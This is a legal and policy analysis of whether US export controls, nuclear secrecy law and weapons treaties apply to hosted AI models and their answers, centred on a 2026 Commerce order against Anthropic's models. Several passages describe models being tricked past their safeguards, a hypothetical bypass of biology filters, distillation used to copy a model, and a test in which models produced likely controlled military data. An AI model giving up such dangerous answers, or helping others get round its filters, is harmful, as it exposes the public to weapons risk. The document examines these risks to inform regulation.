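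However, the power covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", according to the FindLaw text of the section. Under subsection (a), in Title 50 of the US Code, the president leads a process in which several agencies identify emerging technologies. The process must include a public comment period. The four House members asked whether Commerce had gone through this process before naming Anthropic's models. If it hadn't, Lutnick used the interim power on technology that the agencies had not yet identified, which is hard to reconcile with the section's wording.

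The regulation, section 744.22 of the EAR, requires a licence if an exporter knows that an item is meant for military-intelligence use in certain countries. Under paragraph (b), BIS can also require a licence by letter if there is an unacceptable risk of such use. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models, according to a Reuters report published in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

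### The government's best argument

The Commerce Department hasn't publicly explained why it thinks access is an export, so the only guides to its reasoning are the letter and the arguments lawyers expect it to make.

Rozenshtein calls model weights the cleanest fit for export controls. If Anthropic sent a copy to a data centre in Frankfurt, it would be exporting the model in the ordinary sense. A foreign engineer in San Francisco who works directly with the weights probably receives a release of technology too, if weights count as technology. So the order had a reasonable legal basis for some of Anthropic's own activities. But a control on weights wouldn't apply to ordinary users, and Rozenshtein warns that it could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

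For everyone else, the government could argue from the purpose of the controls. A foreign intelligence officer who wants to find flaws in a power company's software needs only the model's answers, not a copy of the model. If export law covered the weights but not the answers, a company could give a hostile government nearly all of a model's value without sending it the weights.

The worldwide scope also has a practical justification. Anthropic admitted that it couldn't tell who its users were, so it couldn't have kept out a Russian officer who signed up as a Canadian student. Section 744.22(b) lets BIS act on a risk without waiting for proof. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for finding such a risk, though the firm says that requiring a licence for every foreign person is unprecedented.

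### Copying a model by asking it questions

The government's most specific argument for treating access as a release is the risk of distillation, in which a company sends a trained model a very large number of questions and uses the answers to train a model of its own. The new model learns to imitate the old one, although its developer never sees the original weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* expects Commerce to make this argument.

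Anthropic's own statements would help the government here, because the company has often warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek extracted abilities from its models in this way. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) also mentions reporting that officials acted partly because a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. That report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the issue.

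Harvard Law Review responds by comparing hosted models to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code, the compiled form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can, with difficulty, partly reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, answering a question shouldn't count as a release just because distillation is possible.

The comparison is imperfect because distillation may be much easier than reconstructing a large program. But even if a court fully accepted the distillation argument, it would justify only a narrower order than the one Lutnick sent. Copying a model takes a very large number of questions, and a provider can detect or limit unusually heavy use. A hospital employee in Toronto who asks for help with a spreadsheet isn't copying the model. Fable 5's launch safeguards already diverted some suspected distillation requests to the older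 model.

BIS had also dealt with distillation differently in ECCN 4E091, its former list entry for model weights. A rule in that entry could control the weights of a small model trained on a large model's answers, while leaving foreign users free to ask the large model questions.

The weapons risk depends on which answers the copier can collect. If the provider reliably blocks answers about producing a toxin, a copy won't learn them from that source. If the safeguards fail, someone could end up with a small private model that can give the dangerous answers and that no provider monitors. That would be a good reason for a rule on bulk access, but it doesn't make each login a release of the model.

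### Why access probably isn't an export

The legal question depends on where the user is. For a Canadian in Toronto, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic sent or took the model out of the United States, but the weights stay on Anthropic's computers and only an answer crosses the border. Whether a dangerous answer can itself be controlled technology is a separate question, and Lutnick's order named the two models rather than any particular answers.

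To cover a Canadian in Manhattan, Commerce would have to rely on the deemed-export rule, which requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review notes that a user of Fable never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to technology isn't a release because it doesn't "reveal" the technology. Even seeing an item briefly isn't necessarily a release. Using a chatbot shows a person what it can do but reveals very little about how to build one.

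BIS had taken a similar view of cloud computing, in which customers use software on a provider's machines. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote access as outside export control if the provider transferred no technology or source code. Companies have relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website when Mayer Brown wrote on 30 June. BIS can change its position, but it would normally be expected to explain why, and Lutnick gave no explanation in his letter.

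Congress seems to have understood the law the same way. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to items covered by the EAR. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power now. It is only moderate evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that already exists. BIS's rule on chips for foreign data centres is further evidence, because it requires a licence to export the chips but does not treat each foreign customer's login as an export.

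The Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could also invoke the exclusion for published material, since Fable 5 was widely available. This objection looks weaker, because anyone could use the service but nobody could download the model or pass it on.

The mismatch between section 744.22 and the worldwide order is more serious. The regulation lists Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus the countries in two groups that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses for terrorism and embargo controls. It also covers military-intelligence bodies abroad, but according to the text on the BIS website, a body outside the listed countries counts only if BIS has identified it. BIS had therefore already dealt with the problem of foreign agents in friendly countries by naming organisations, whereas Lutnick's order also covered every French and Japanese user.

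The government can reply that it had no narrower option once Anthropic said it couldn't check nationality. But it could say the same about almost any popular online service. If BIS could apply a rule about a few countries worldwide whenever a provider doesn't verify its users, the list of countries would hardly limit BIS.

These objections suggest that the order, as applied to ordinary users, more likely than not exceeded BIS's authority. Its legal basis was much stronger for foreign staff who handled the weights. The uncertainty also burdens companies. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised clients to check whether foreign employees could reach the models indirectly, for example through a sales or coding tool that sends requests to Claude automatically. On the government's reading, a US business could export a model without its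 staff knowing which model the tool was using.

### Whether a weapons letter would have been stronger

If the Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's biology safeguards and get the model to explain how to produce a toxin on the control list, BIS could have based its letter on the weapons catch-alls instead of the military-intelligence rule.

A letter under section 744.4, the chemical and biological catch-all, would have solved the country problem, because that section applies worldwide. It also wouldn't have required the agencies to identify an emerging technology first. But section 744.4 covers exports, re-exports and transfers of items, so BIS would still have needed to show that giving a user only the model's answers counts as an export.

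Section 744.6 avoids that question because it restricts services by US persons such as Anthropic. The statute supports this approach. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) explains that Congress directed the president to control exports and also US persons' activities connected with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

| Legal basis | What needs a licence | Geographical reach | Must access count as an export? |
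| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), cited in June | Exports of identified emerging technology | No fixed list of countries | Yes |
| Section 744.22, cited in June | Exports that risk military-intelligence use | Named countries and their listed bodies abroad | Yes |
| Section 744.4 | Exports that risk chemical or biological weapons use | Worldwide | Yes |
| Section 744.6 | US persons' services that could support such weapons | Worldwide | No |

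A letter under section 744.6 would therefore have had the best chance, but probably not if it covered every foreign user. BIS could meet the "could involve" threshold much more easily for an anonymous customer who repeatedly asked how to produce a toxin than for a Canadian who used the model to draft emails. Its earlier letters to chip companies usually concerned particular customers, as Just Security notes, and even its general 2022 notice covered only support for advanced chip production in China.

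A better letter would have restricted only certain subjects. BIS could have required a licence before Anthropic answered detailed questions about listed agents from foreign users whose identity and purpose the company hadn't checked. Anthropic already had filters that separated some biology requests from the rest, so it could perhaps have complied without taking the model away from programmers. Such an order would still have faced a First Amendment challenge.

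BIS would also have had to decide what kind of danger justifies a letter. Hoefer describes two possible standards. Under an incremental-risk standard, the government asks whether a model gives an adversary something it couldn't get elsewhere. Under a capability-based standard, a dangerous ability is enough, even if competing models have it too. Anthropic's defence in June, that older models could do the same things, is relevant only under the incremental-risk standard.

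The first standard is more attractive for most software, but it works badly when several companies develop models with dangerous capabilities at about the same time. By late 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had reported serious biological capabilities in their newest models. Each could tell BIS that blocking its own model would achieve little while the other's stayed available. The second standard avoids that excuse, but to apply it fairly, BIS would have to write to every developer with a comparable model, and a public rule would then make more sense than private letters.

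Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category on its control list, to set out the technical features of the models it is worried about. All developers would then know where the limit was. A list entry wouldn't settle whether access to a hosted model is an export, so BIS would still need section 744.6 or a new statute to control ordinary use.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for a similar power shortly before the order. In an essay quoted in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), he argued that the government should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks in four areas, including cybersecurity and biological weapons. He also wanted third-party assessment and protection against political favouritism. Forecast International thinks the essay might have hampered Anthropic in court, but supporting a power that Congress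 could create does not mean conceding that BIS already has it.

### Limits on court review

Anthropic would have had fewer legal options than most companies that object to a federal order. 50 U.S.C. 4821 generally exempts BIS's export-control functions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the sections on rulemaking and judicial review. BIS can therefore change its position without asking for public comment, and a company can't use the Act to ask a judge whether BIS's decision was "arbitrary and capricious", the usual test for agency decisions.

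In February and March 2026, in a separate dispute, President Trump and Secretary of War Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic sued, and the government had to produce its record of the reasons for those decisions. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes that record as "slim." By contrast, a company challenging an export order has no right under the Administrative Procedure Act to that kind of review, even if the evidence behind the order is equally thin.

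A company can still claim that BIS violated the Constitution or acted outside its legal powers. The second claim is hard to win because the Supreme Court, in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), limited it to cases in which an agency has gone entirely beyond its powers and against a specific prohibition in a statute. No statute specifically prohibits BIS from treating access as an export, so a judge could think that BIS had misread its own rules and still refuse to set the order aside.

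The law makes an exception for civil penalties, which BIS can impose only after a formal hearing. Anthropic could in theory have kept the models running, waited for a fine and challenged the order then. Few companies would try this, because a wilful violation is also a crime.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, a US company that had built its platform on Fable 5, brought the only known lawsuit over the June order. It sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June, and Anthropic was not a party. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction. Legion had employees in Canada, so it could have lost some access even if Anthropic had been able to sort users by nationality.

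Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion also argued that using a hosted model is not a release, and that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", a category that US sanctions law protects.

The court never ruled on Legion's claims. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) noted on 31 July. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said that companies building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". A future customer could raise the same claims, but a judge would have to rule before Commerce withdrew the order. In June, Commerce withdrew its order a week after Legion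 sued.

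## Who exports the weapons information a model writes?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to include any "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". Whether or not a login is an export, a hosted model's reply to a user abroad fits that definition. If someone in Kenya asks a US model about a toxin, for example, the reply travels from an American data centre to Kenya. Whether the reply needs a licence depends on what it contains.

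If a model's provider exports listed technology, it needs a licence because of the technology's content and destination, whatever the provider knows about the user's plans. This rule is stricter than the catch-all controls, which depend on that knowledge.

### Why the author doesn't matter

Neither the definition of "technology" in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772* nor the ITAR's definition of technical data requires a human author. Just Security concludes that both definitions clearly cover text written by a model, since a missile schematic is as dangerous in a chat window as in a leaked document. That conclusion is hard to dispute on the wording of the rules. British law seems to work similarly. 3PB's *AI and Intellectual Property* argues that a model counts as controlled technology only if it meets a listed specification or conveys information necessary for a controlled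 item.

However, plenty of alarming text isn't controlled. As with weights, the control list generally covers only technology that is "required" for a listed item. BIS gives the example of a product that needs a licence only if it runs at 400 MHz or faster. If three production techniques get the product to 399 MHz and two more get it to 400 MHz or above, only the last two are "required".

A method peculiar to producing a listed toxin is probably controlled, but advice on keeping a laboratory clean isn't controlled just because a toxin producer would find it useful. General-purpose model weights usually aren't peculiar to producing any listed item. A single answer can be entirely about one toxin, so it fits into export law more easily than the model that wrote it.

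Berkeley Lab's *Technical Data Technology* says that technical data under the ITAR does not include general scientific principles commonly taught in schools and universities, or basic descriptions of what a military item does. A model's wrong answer may not count as technical data either, because information that doesn't work is unlikely to be "necessary" to produce anything.

### The entries for pathogens and toxins

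ECCN 1E001 covers technology for developing or producing listed pathogens and toxins, among many other materials, and ECCN 1E351 covers technology for disposing of them. Three other entries list the agents themselves. In the text published with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Allied Governments Favorable Treatment* (2023), the main entry has 59 lines for viruses, 22 for bacteria, 21 for toxins and two for fungi. A separate entry covers plant diseases.

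The third entry covers genetic material and genetically modified organisms, including any modified organism that contains a gene specific to a listed virus. The list therefore covers some agents that don't exist yet, but not a new agent that isn't derived from a listed one.

These entries can cover more or less than what is dangerous. An answer about safely destroying a stock of a listed virus could be controlled technology under 1E351, even though following it would make the world safer. Vaccines have their own entry, which 1E001 expressly excludes. A model can therefore explain how to formulate a vaccine without releasing technology under 1E001, provided it doesn't also explain how to produce the listed pathogen.

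Whether a licence is needed also depends on the reader's country. Since December 2023, most of this technology has needed no licence for members of the Australia Group, which include India, Mexico and Turkey as well as close US allies. In 2021, BIS approved about 1,000 applications to export these agents and the related technology to member countries and denied none. Because of the Chemical Weapons Convention, technology for producing the toxins ricin and saxitoxin still needs a licence for every destination, including Canada.

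### The Law Reform Institute's test

The Law Reform Institute, whose president and head of AI policy co-wrote the article with Bloomfield on safety testing, checked whether public models produce controlled information. Working with an expert who had helped the State Department decide which items fall under the ITAR, it asked models from four leading US developers about several categories of military item. Every model produced information that would likely qualify as ITAR technical data in at least one category, according to Just Security.

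The testers asked straightforward questions and didn't try to get round the models' safeguards. That makes the result more worrying, because a determined user could probably get more. It also suggests that the developers' filters weren't designed to detect this kind of information. Developers have built their strongest safeguards around particular dangers such as biological weapons, whereas the ITAR cover items ranging from fighter jets to anthrax modified for war.

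The test shows much less about CBRN weapons. The institute hasn't disclosed which categories it tested, to avoid giving readers a guide to evading the rules, so the successes may all have involved conventional arms. The institute wanted to show that the problem exists, not to measure how often it occurs. Nobody built anything from the answers to check whether they were accurate. "Likely" reflects one expert's judgement, which no agency or court has confirmed.

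An independent group could repeat the test on listed toxins and pathogens and have a government laboratory check the answers. Without that, the institute has good evidence that models can write ITAR data but little evidence about weapons of mass destruction in particular.

### Finding the exporter

In an ordinary sale, the exporter is easy to identify. If Boeing ships parts to a foreign airline, Boeing is the exporter. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States who has authority "to determine and control the sending of items out of the United States". A user in Kenya doesn't meet that definition because they aren't in the United States.

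Just Security therefore argues that the exporter is the company that built the model, runs it and gives the user access. That company decides who gets an account and which answers to block, even if its control is imperfect. The reasoning is persuasive for a company like Anthropic that serves its own model. Other arrangements are harder to judge, and the rules were not written with them in mind. The likely results are as follows.

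| Arrangement | Likely exporter of the answer |
| --- | --- |
| A US developer's own chatbot answers a user abroad | The developer |
| A US start-up sells a foreign customer an app built on the developer's model | The start-up, and possibly the developer |
| A US cloud company runs a Chinese open model for a foreign customer | The cloud company |
| An American runs an open model at home and emails the answer abroad | The American |
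| Someone abroad downloads an open model and runs it there | Probably nobody |

The start-up knows its customers, but the developer runs the model and its filters, so each controls part of the export. A contract between them could settle who applies for licences, but it wouldn't bind BIS. In the last case, a computer abroad generates the answer, so the answer isn't sent from the United States.

Users may be responsible even when they aren't the exporter. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, a person who causes a release of technology to themselves or someone else needs the same authorisation as an exporter would. The rule gives the use of passwords and similar access information as an example, but it also covers other ways of causing a release. A foreign student in Boston who deliberately got a model to reveal controlled production methods might therefore have violated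 the EAR along with the provider. BIS would find it much easier to pursue the provider, which has a known address and records of the conversation.

### Liability without fault

BIS can impose civil penalties without proving intent, so a provider wouldn't automatically escape liability if a user tricked the model into answering, according to Just Security.

Suppose a provider's filter blocks 99% of answers containing controlled toxin technology. If users in countries where the export requires a licence would have received 1,000 such answers without the filter, they would still receive ten with it, and each could be a separate violation. The filter would matter a great deal to public safety, but under strict liability it would only reduce the number of violations.

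In a criminal case, however, prosecutors must prove that the violation was wilful. A company that tried hard to block the ten answers would have a good defence. A company that knew from its tests that the model regularly gave out production methods for a listed toxin, and released it anyway, would have a weaker one.

### When public facts add up to something new

A provider's most natural defence is that the model learned everything from public sources, so the exclusion for published information applies. The examples in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* include open libraries, conferences and websites. Material taught in university catalogue courses or printed in patents is generally outside the rules too. Much of what a chatbot writes about biology probably qualifies for exclusion.

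The defence gets weaker when the model adds to what is already public. Suppose three public papers each explain part of how to produce a listed toxin, and a model combines them into one set of instructions. Just Security argues that organising scattered public facts into structured guidance can create new controlled information. That seems too broad if the model only collects what the papers contain, because someone who photocopied the three papers into one binder and posted it to Kenya could then need a licence too.

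The argument that export controls apply is much stronger if none of the papers explains how their steps fit together and the model works it out. That detail was never public, so the exclusion for published information shouldn't cover it. But the provider would have trouble showing whether the information in an answer was already public. A published source would prove that it was, but the model may not be able to name one, and a failed search doesn't prove that none exists.

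Each of the chatbot's answers goes to a single user, so the answers aren't public even if the chatbot is on a public website. As with model weights, the provider could normally avoid the EAR by posting an answer for everyone to read, even if sending it privately to one student would require a licence.

The ITAR may not exclude the same information. Their public-domain exclusion depends on a list of channels, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 120.11 Public domain* (2016) begins that list with newsstands, bookshops and unrestricted subscriptions. Just Security warns that some material on the internet could therefore meet the EAR's test but not the ITAR's.

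### Why providers can't simply comply

To apply these rules to a conversation, a provider would need to know whether the answer contains controlled technology, whether someone has already published it, and the reader's nationality and location, all in the few seconds before the answer appears.

An expert can take hours to answer the first two questions. If ten million users each send ten prompts a day, the model writes 100 million answers. Even if only one in 100,000 needs expert review, that is 1,000 answers a day. At two hours each, the provider would need 250 experts working eight-hour days, and users would have to wait for the reviews.

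Identifying the reader is no easier, because people can lie about their location and nationality. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic a 90-minute deadline. The company had no reliable way to sort its users, so it shut everyone out. With more time it could build a better system, but users would then have to show a passport even for harmless tasks, such as getting help with a spreadsheet.

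Just Security describes the result as a trilemma. Providers can't classify answers in real time, can't block every subject on the control lists without crippling their products, and can't ignore the rules without risking penalties. The lists cover aerospace, advanced manufacturing and much of modern electronics, so a model that refused to discuss these subjects would be of little use to engineers.

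The problem is more manageable for biological and chemical weapons, because a filter would only have to detect production methods for about a hundred kinds of agent rather than all controlled technology. The model could still answer a doctor's questions about symptoms and treatment, since the main export control entries concern developing, producing and disposing of the agents. Researchers with a good reason to ask could get fuller access after an identity check, much as Anthropic restricts its Mythos models to vetted organisations. Until then, some legitimate scientists would be refused, especially those at small institutions that no provider has vetted.

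### Objections to controlling answers

A refusal by an American model achieves little if a Chinese open model gives the same answer. The EAR have procedures for loosening a control when comparable items are available from foreign sources. But officials assess one item at a time, and Just Security points out that the procedures were not designed for models that can write about thousands of controlled items.

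Broad refusals could also send customers elsewhere. Lawfare, criticising the June ban on foreign users, notes that Singapore's national model now builds on Qwen, a Chinese open model. Losing customers is a serious concern if American models refuse ordinary engineering questions, but much less of one if they refuse questions about toxin production, because few governments or businesses choose a model for help with that.

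Hoefer objects more generally that export rules were built around separate transfers of an identifiable item, whereas a hosted model is continuously available. This objection is stronger when applied to a user's login than to the model's answers, since each answer is a separate piece of text that goes from one party to another, much like an email. Export rules are still difficult to apply to an answer because the sender hasn't read it.

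Export controls on model outputs also face a free-speech objection. Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment may give these outputs some protection (*Constitutional Law and AI Governance*). Requiring a licence before a model answers would look like a prior restraint, particularly if the information came from public sources.

The Law Reform Institute recommends that the agencies set strict expectations for the most sensitive technology and looser ones for ordinary dual-use items, rather than enforce the present rules to the letter. It also wants them to take account of what foreign models can do. That is sensible. For listed toxins and pathogens, BIS could require providers to run tested filters and report serious failures, and penalize only those that didn't. Providers would at least know what they had to do, which is unclear under a rule that makes every stray answer a violation.

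### Nuclear secrets that nobody stole

Export law leaves information uncontrolled unless a rule covers it, but the Atomic Energy Act treats all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons as Restricted Data until the government declassifies it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The definition also covers data on producing special nuclear material and on using it to generate energy, though the government has declassified much of this.

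The definition has no exception for work based only on public sources. Read literally, it covers a correct and still-classified detail of bomb design that a model derives from physics textbooks. It also applies inside the United States, so it could cover a model's answer to an American in Ohio, which export controls would not.

A provider doesn't commit a crime merely because its model writes Restricted Data. The main disclosure offence requires intent to harm the United States or help a foreign nation, or at least reason to believe that the data will be used that way. A provider that didn't know its model could produce the data would probably be safe, but one that kept offering it after a warning from the Energy Department might not be. The government can also ask a court to stop a disclosure, as it did in 1979.

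### *United States v. Progressive*

That year the journalist Howard Morland wrote "The H-Bomb Secret" for *The Progressive*, a small magazine in Wisconsin. Morland said all his information came from unclassified sources, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. The government replied that the article still contained Restricted Data. President Carter personally approved the lawsuit, writing "Good move, proceed" on the attorney general's memo, as The Bulwark's *Do You Want to Know a Secret* (2023) recounts.

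The government also argued that even if each fact was public, putting the facts together could create something dangerous enough to restrain, an argument that would suit a case about AI. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication on 9 March and issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He saw no good reason why the public needed the technical details for an informed debate. He wrote that a mistake in the magazine's favour could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

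The magazine asked the judge to reconsider the injunction. His opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, 1979) set out the magazine's argument that the article's three key concepts were already in the public domain, so the injunction couldn't keep them from other countries. He left the injunction in place. While an appeal was pending, other publications printed the secret and the government gave up. *The Progressive* ran the article in its November issue, after a delay that The Bulwark puts at six months and 19 days.

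No appeal court ever decided whether the government can treat privately derived information as born secret, so the case is one trial judge's preliminary ruling and fairly weak precedent. It does show that a judge may restrain speech drawn from open sources if the possible harm is great enough, and that modestly speeding up a weapons programme may be enough.

Applying the ruling to a model would be difficult. Warren had one article to assess and could compare it with what was already public. A model can write any number of versions of an answer, so a judge would have to order the provider to block a subject. A broad order could also stop legitimate discussion of nuclear history, reactor safety and arms control, while a narrow one might describe the detail the government wanted to hide. The 1979 lawsuit also revealed information, because the government's decision to sue signalled that Morland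 was at least partly right.

An open-weight model would be an even harder case. If it could derive a classified design, officials might argue that its weights contained Restricted Data, even though no one had put any secret into them. The Act's broad wording gives that argument some support. But the argument implies that a file could become secret because of what someone might later ask the model, and a court would probably want clearer instructions from Congress before accepting that.

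### Nuclear assistance and joint work on filters

Much nuclear know-how is sensitive but not classified. The Energy Department controls technology for producing special nuclear material under rules known as Part 810. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* places that technology outside the EAR. A US company needs authorisation to help produce such material abroad, and sharing technology counts as help. The department gives a general authorisation for some kinds of civilian reactor assistance to listed countries, but help with enrichment or reprocessing needs specific approval.

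If a hosted model gave a foreign engineer unpublished advice on enrichment, the provider could face questions under Part 810 similar to those it would face under the EAR for advice on a toxin. Part 810 also excludes publicly available information, so the provider would have to determine whether the model had added anything to what was already public. Like the export catch-alls, Part 810 and the law on Restricted Data are poorly suited to dirty bombs, since building one needn't involve a nuclear explosive, plutonium or enriched uranium.

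Developers find it harder to check a model's answers about nuclear weapons than about biology. Their staff usually lack security clearances, so they can't tell whether an alarming answer about bomb design is correct, and the officials who can tell aren't free to explain why.

Anthropic has tried to solve this by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after the US nuclear arsenal. Government specialists tested its models and gave the company a list of warning signs that its staff could lawfully see. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and the agency had used the list to build a filter that separated worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests. The company could therefore block dangerous questions without learning the secret answers. It can run the filter only on models it hosts, so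 the filter offers no protection once a model's weights are public.

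## Do weapons treaties and criminal laws reach the maker of a tool?

Whether export controls and nuclear secrecy law apply to a model's answer depends largely on what the answer contains. The treaties against chemical and biological weapons, and the US criminal laws that implement them, apply based on what people do and why, so they can cover a weapon that no list mentions. They also ban helping others get such weapons, and a prosecutor might try to use that ban against a company whose model gave the help.

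### Chemical weapons defined by purpose

A country that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention promises never to make, hold, transfer or use chemical weapons. It also promises in Article I never "to assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the convention forbids. "Anyone" covers a lone chemist as well as another government.

The Chemical Weapons Convention treats any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and has types and amounts that fit that purpose. A waterworks can therefore lawfully hold chlorine that would be a chemical weapon if someone put it in a bomb. The convention's lists of chemicals, called schedules, only determine what members must declare and what inspectors check. Its definition of a toxic chemical, which Alexanian, Berman and colleagues quote in *The Biological Weapons Convention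 in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*, applies "regardless of their origin or of their method of production".

A new compound designed by an AI model is therefore covered as soon as someone makes it to poison people. The same rule covered a human design, the Novichok nerve agent used in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The agent was a chemical weapon even though the Novichok family was on none of the schedules at the time. Members added Novichok agents to the schedules the following year.

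An AI model that helps design a chemical weapon is not itself one under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose definition covers only chemicals, munitions and equipment specifically designed for use directly with those munitions. The convention therefore applies to software mainly through its ban on assistance. A state that lent a model to another state's nerve agent programme would break the convention, while a company that did so could break only national criminal law.

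### What chemical inspectors can see

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the convention's inspections. Members declare plants that handle scheduled chemicals above set amounts, and most plants that make over 200 tonnes a year of other organic chemicals. Inspectors visit some of those plants. Nobody has to declare a model, a training run or a data centre. A member can demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory, but none has done so.

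The OPCW asked 15 experts to study AI during 2025. Their report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warns that thousands of chemicals related to known warfare agents may be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls. It also describes a weakness in monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment. A person could design a molecule with one company's software and order it from a remotely operated laboratory without handling any ingredients, so purchase records would give "only a partial picture". Automated laboratories are still most common in advanced research, so this warning is more about the next few years than about current practice.

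Two of the report's 16 recommendations deal directly with toolmakers. Under the first, the OPCW would keep a current list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, paying special attention to tools that the public can use without an identity check. Under the second, it would draw up a list of signs of misuse for national authorities, such as unusual patterns of queries or anonymous access to sensitive tools. The experts also discussed customer checks, filters and tests before release, which vendors could adopt.

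The OPCW has no authority to impose any of this on a software company. It proposes only that its staff "attempt to raise awareness" among vendors and encourage them to govern their tools actively. Many of the other recommendations concern its own use of AI, for example to process declarations and train inspectors. One could still help guard against new weapons, because staff would use AI to map chemicals related to known agents and find dangerous ones that the schedules miss.

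Governments have been supportive but have proposed little that would bind developers. At the annual conference of members in November 2025, the Republic of Korea (2025) noted the "dual nature of AI" and praised the experts' work. In September 2026 China hosted a four-day workshop in Hangzhou, where a vice minister offered to help develop more AI tools for the prohibition of chemical weapons, according to People's Daily's *China to promote int'l cooperation in creating AI public goods* (2026). Lack of funding may be a bigger obstacle. In October, Koblentz's *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026) reported that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

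### A biological treaty with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention also defines weapons by purpose. It bans biological agents and toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. In 2011 its members declared that this ban applies to all relevant scientific developments. Alexanian and colleagues write that international law is generally "technology-neutral", so a treaty covers new technology unless its text excludes it. They were writing about synthetic DNA, but the argument applies equally to a virus designed by a model, though it doesn't make the model itself a biological weapon.

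The Biological Weapons Convention's ban on assistance is narrower than the Chemical Weapons Convention's. Members may not transfer biological weapons "to any recipient whatsoever", but they are barred from assisting only states, groups of states and international organisations. Article IV partly fills this gap by requiring each member to take "any necessary measures" to prevent biological weapons work on its territory, though each government decides which measures are necessary.

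No international body inspects anything under this convention. Members negotiated over a verification protocol in the 1990s, but the talks collapsed in 2001. A BWC working group has been trying again since 2023. Its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (October 2025) encouraged voluntary forecasting of technologies that people might misuse and "continuous vigilance" over emerging and converging technologies. It also said members should develop national measures against the misuse of biology arising from these technologies, taking account of "national circumstances". A government could follow all of these recommendations without placing any duty on an AI developer.

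The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Working Group works by consensus and failed to adopt a final report in December 2025. When it met again in August 2026, its chair opened by citing recent reports of AI-designed viruses not previously seen in nature, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Iran and Russia had objected to the draft in recent sessions, although most delegations supported its general direction. By the end of the August meeting, delegates had formally or informally agreed on 93.5% of the text. An Italian ambassador warned that "the whole process risks imploding" without a deal, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

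The last scheduled session opens on 7 December 2026. If it succeeds, the most useful result for AI would probably be a permanent body to review science and technology. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, has held discussions on how to design this body and offered the OPCW's board of 25 independent scientists as one model. The body could advise governments on what AI-designed agents mean for the convention, but it couldn't inspect a laboratory or a developer.

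### Resolution 1540

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, binds every UN member, including those outside the treaties, and also covers nuclear weapons. States must outlaw attempts by non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, to make or acquire the weapons, as well as assisting or financing those attempts. They must also control exports and other transfers of "related materials".

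The resolution's definition of related materials includes technology only if a treaty or multilateral arrangement covers it or a national control list includes it. BIS deleted its list entry for model weights in November 2026, so the resolution's duty on transfers gives the United States no clear obligation to control weights as such. The duty to outlaw assistance has no similar condition, so knowingly using an unlisted model to help a terrorist group build a weapon should be a crime in every country. The resolution leaves each government to define that crime, including what the helper must know.

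### The two US weapons crimes

In the United States, 18 U.S.C. 229 makes it a crime to knowingly develop, acquire, possess or use a chemical weapon, or "assist or induce, in any way, any person" to do so. The biological weapons statute, 18 U.S.C. 175, carries a penalty of up to life in prison. Its assistance provision covers only knowingly helping "a foreign state or any organization".

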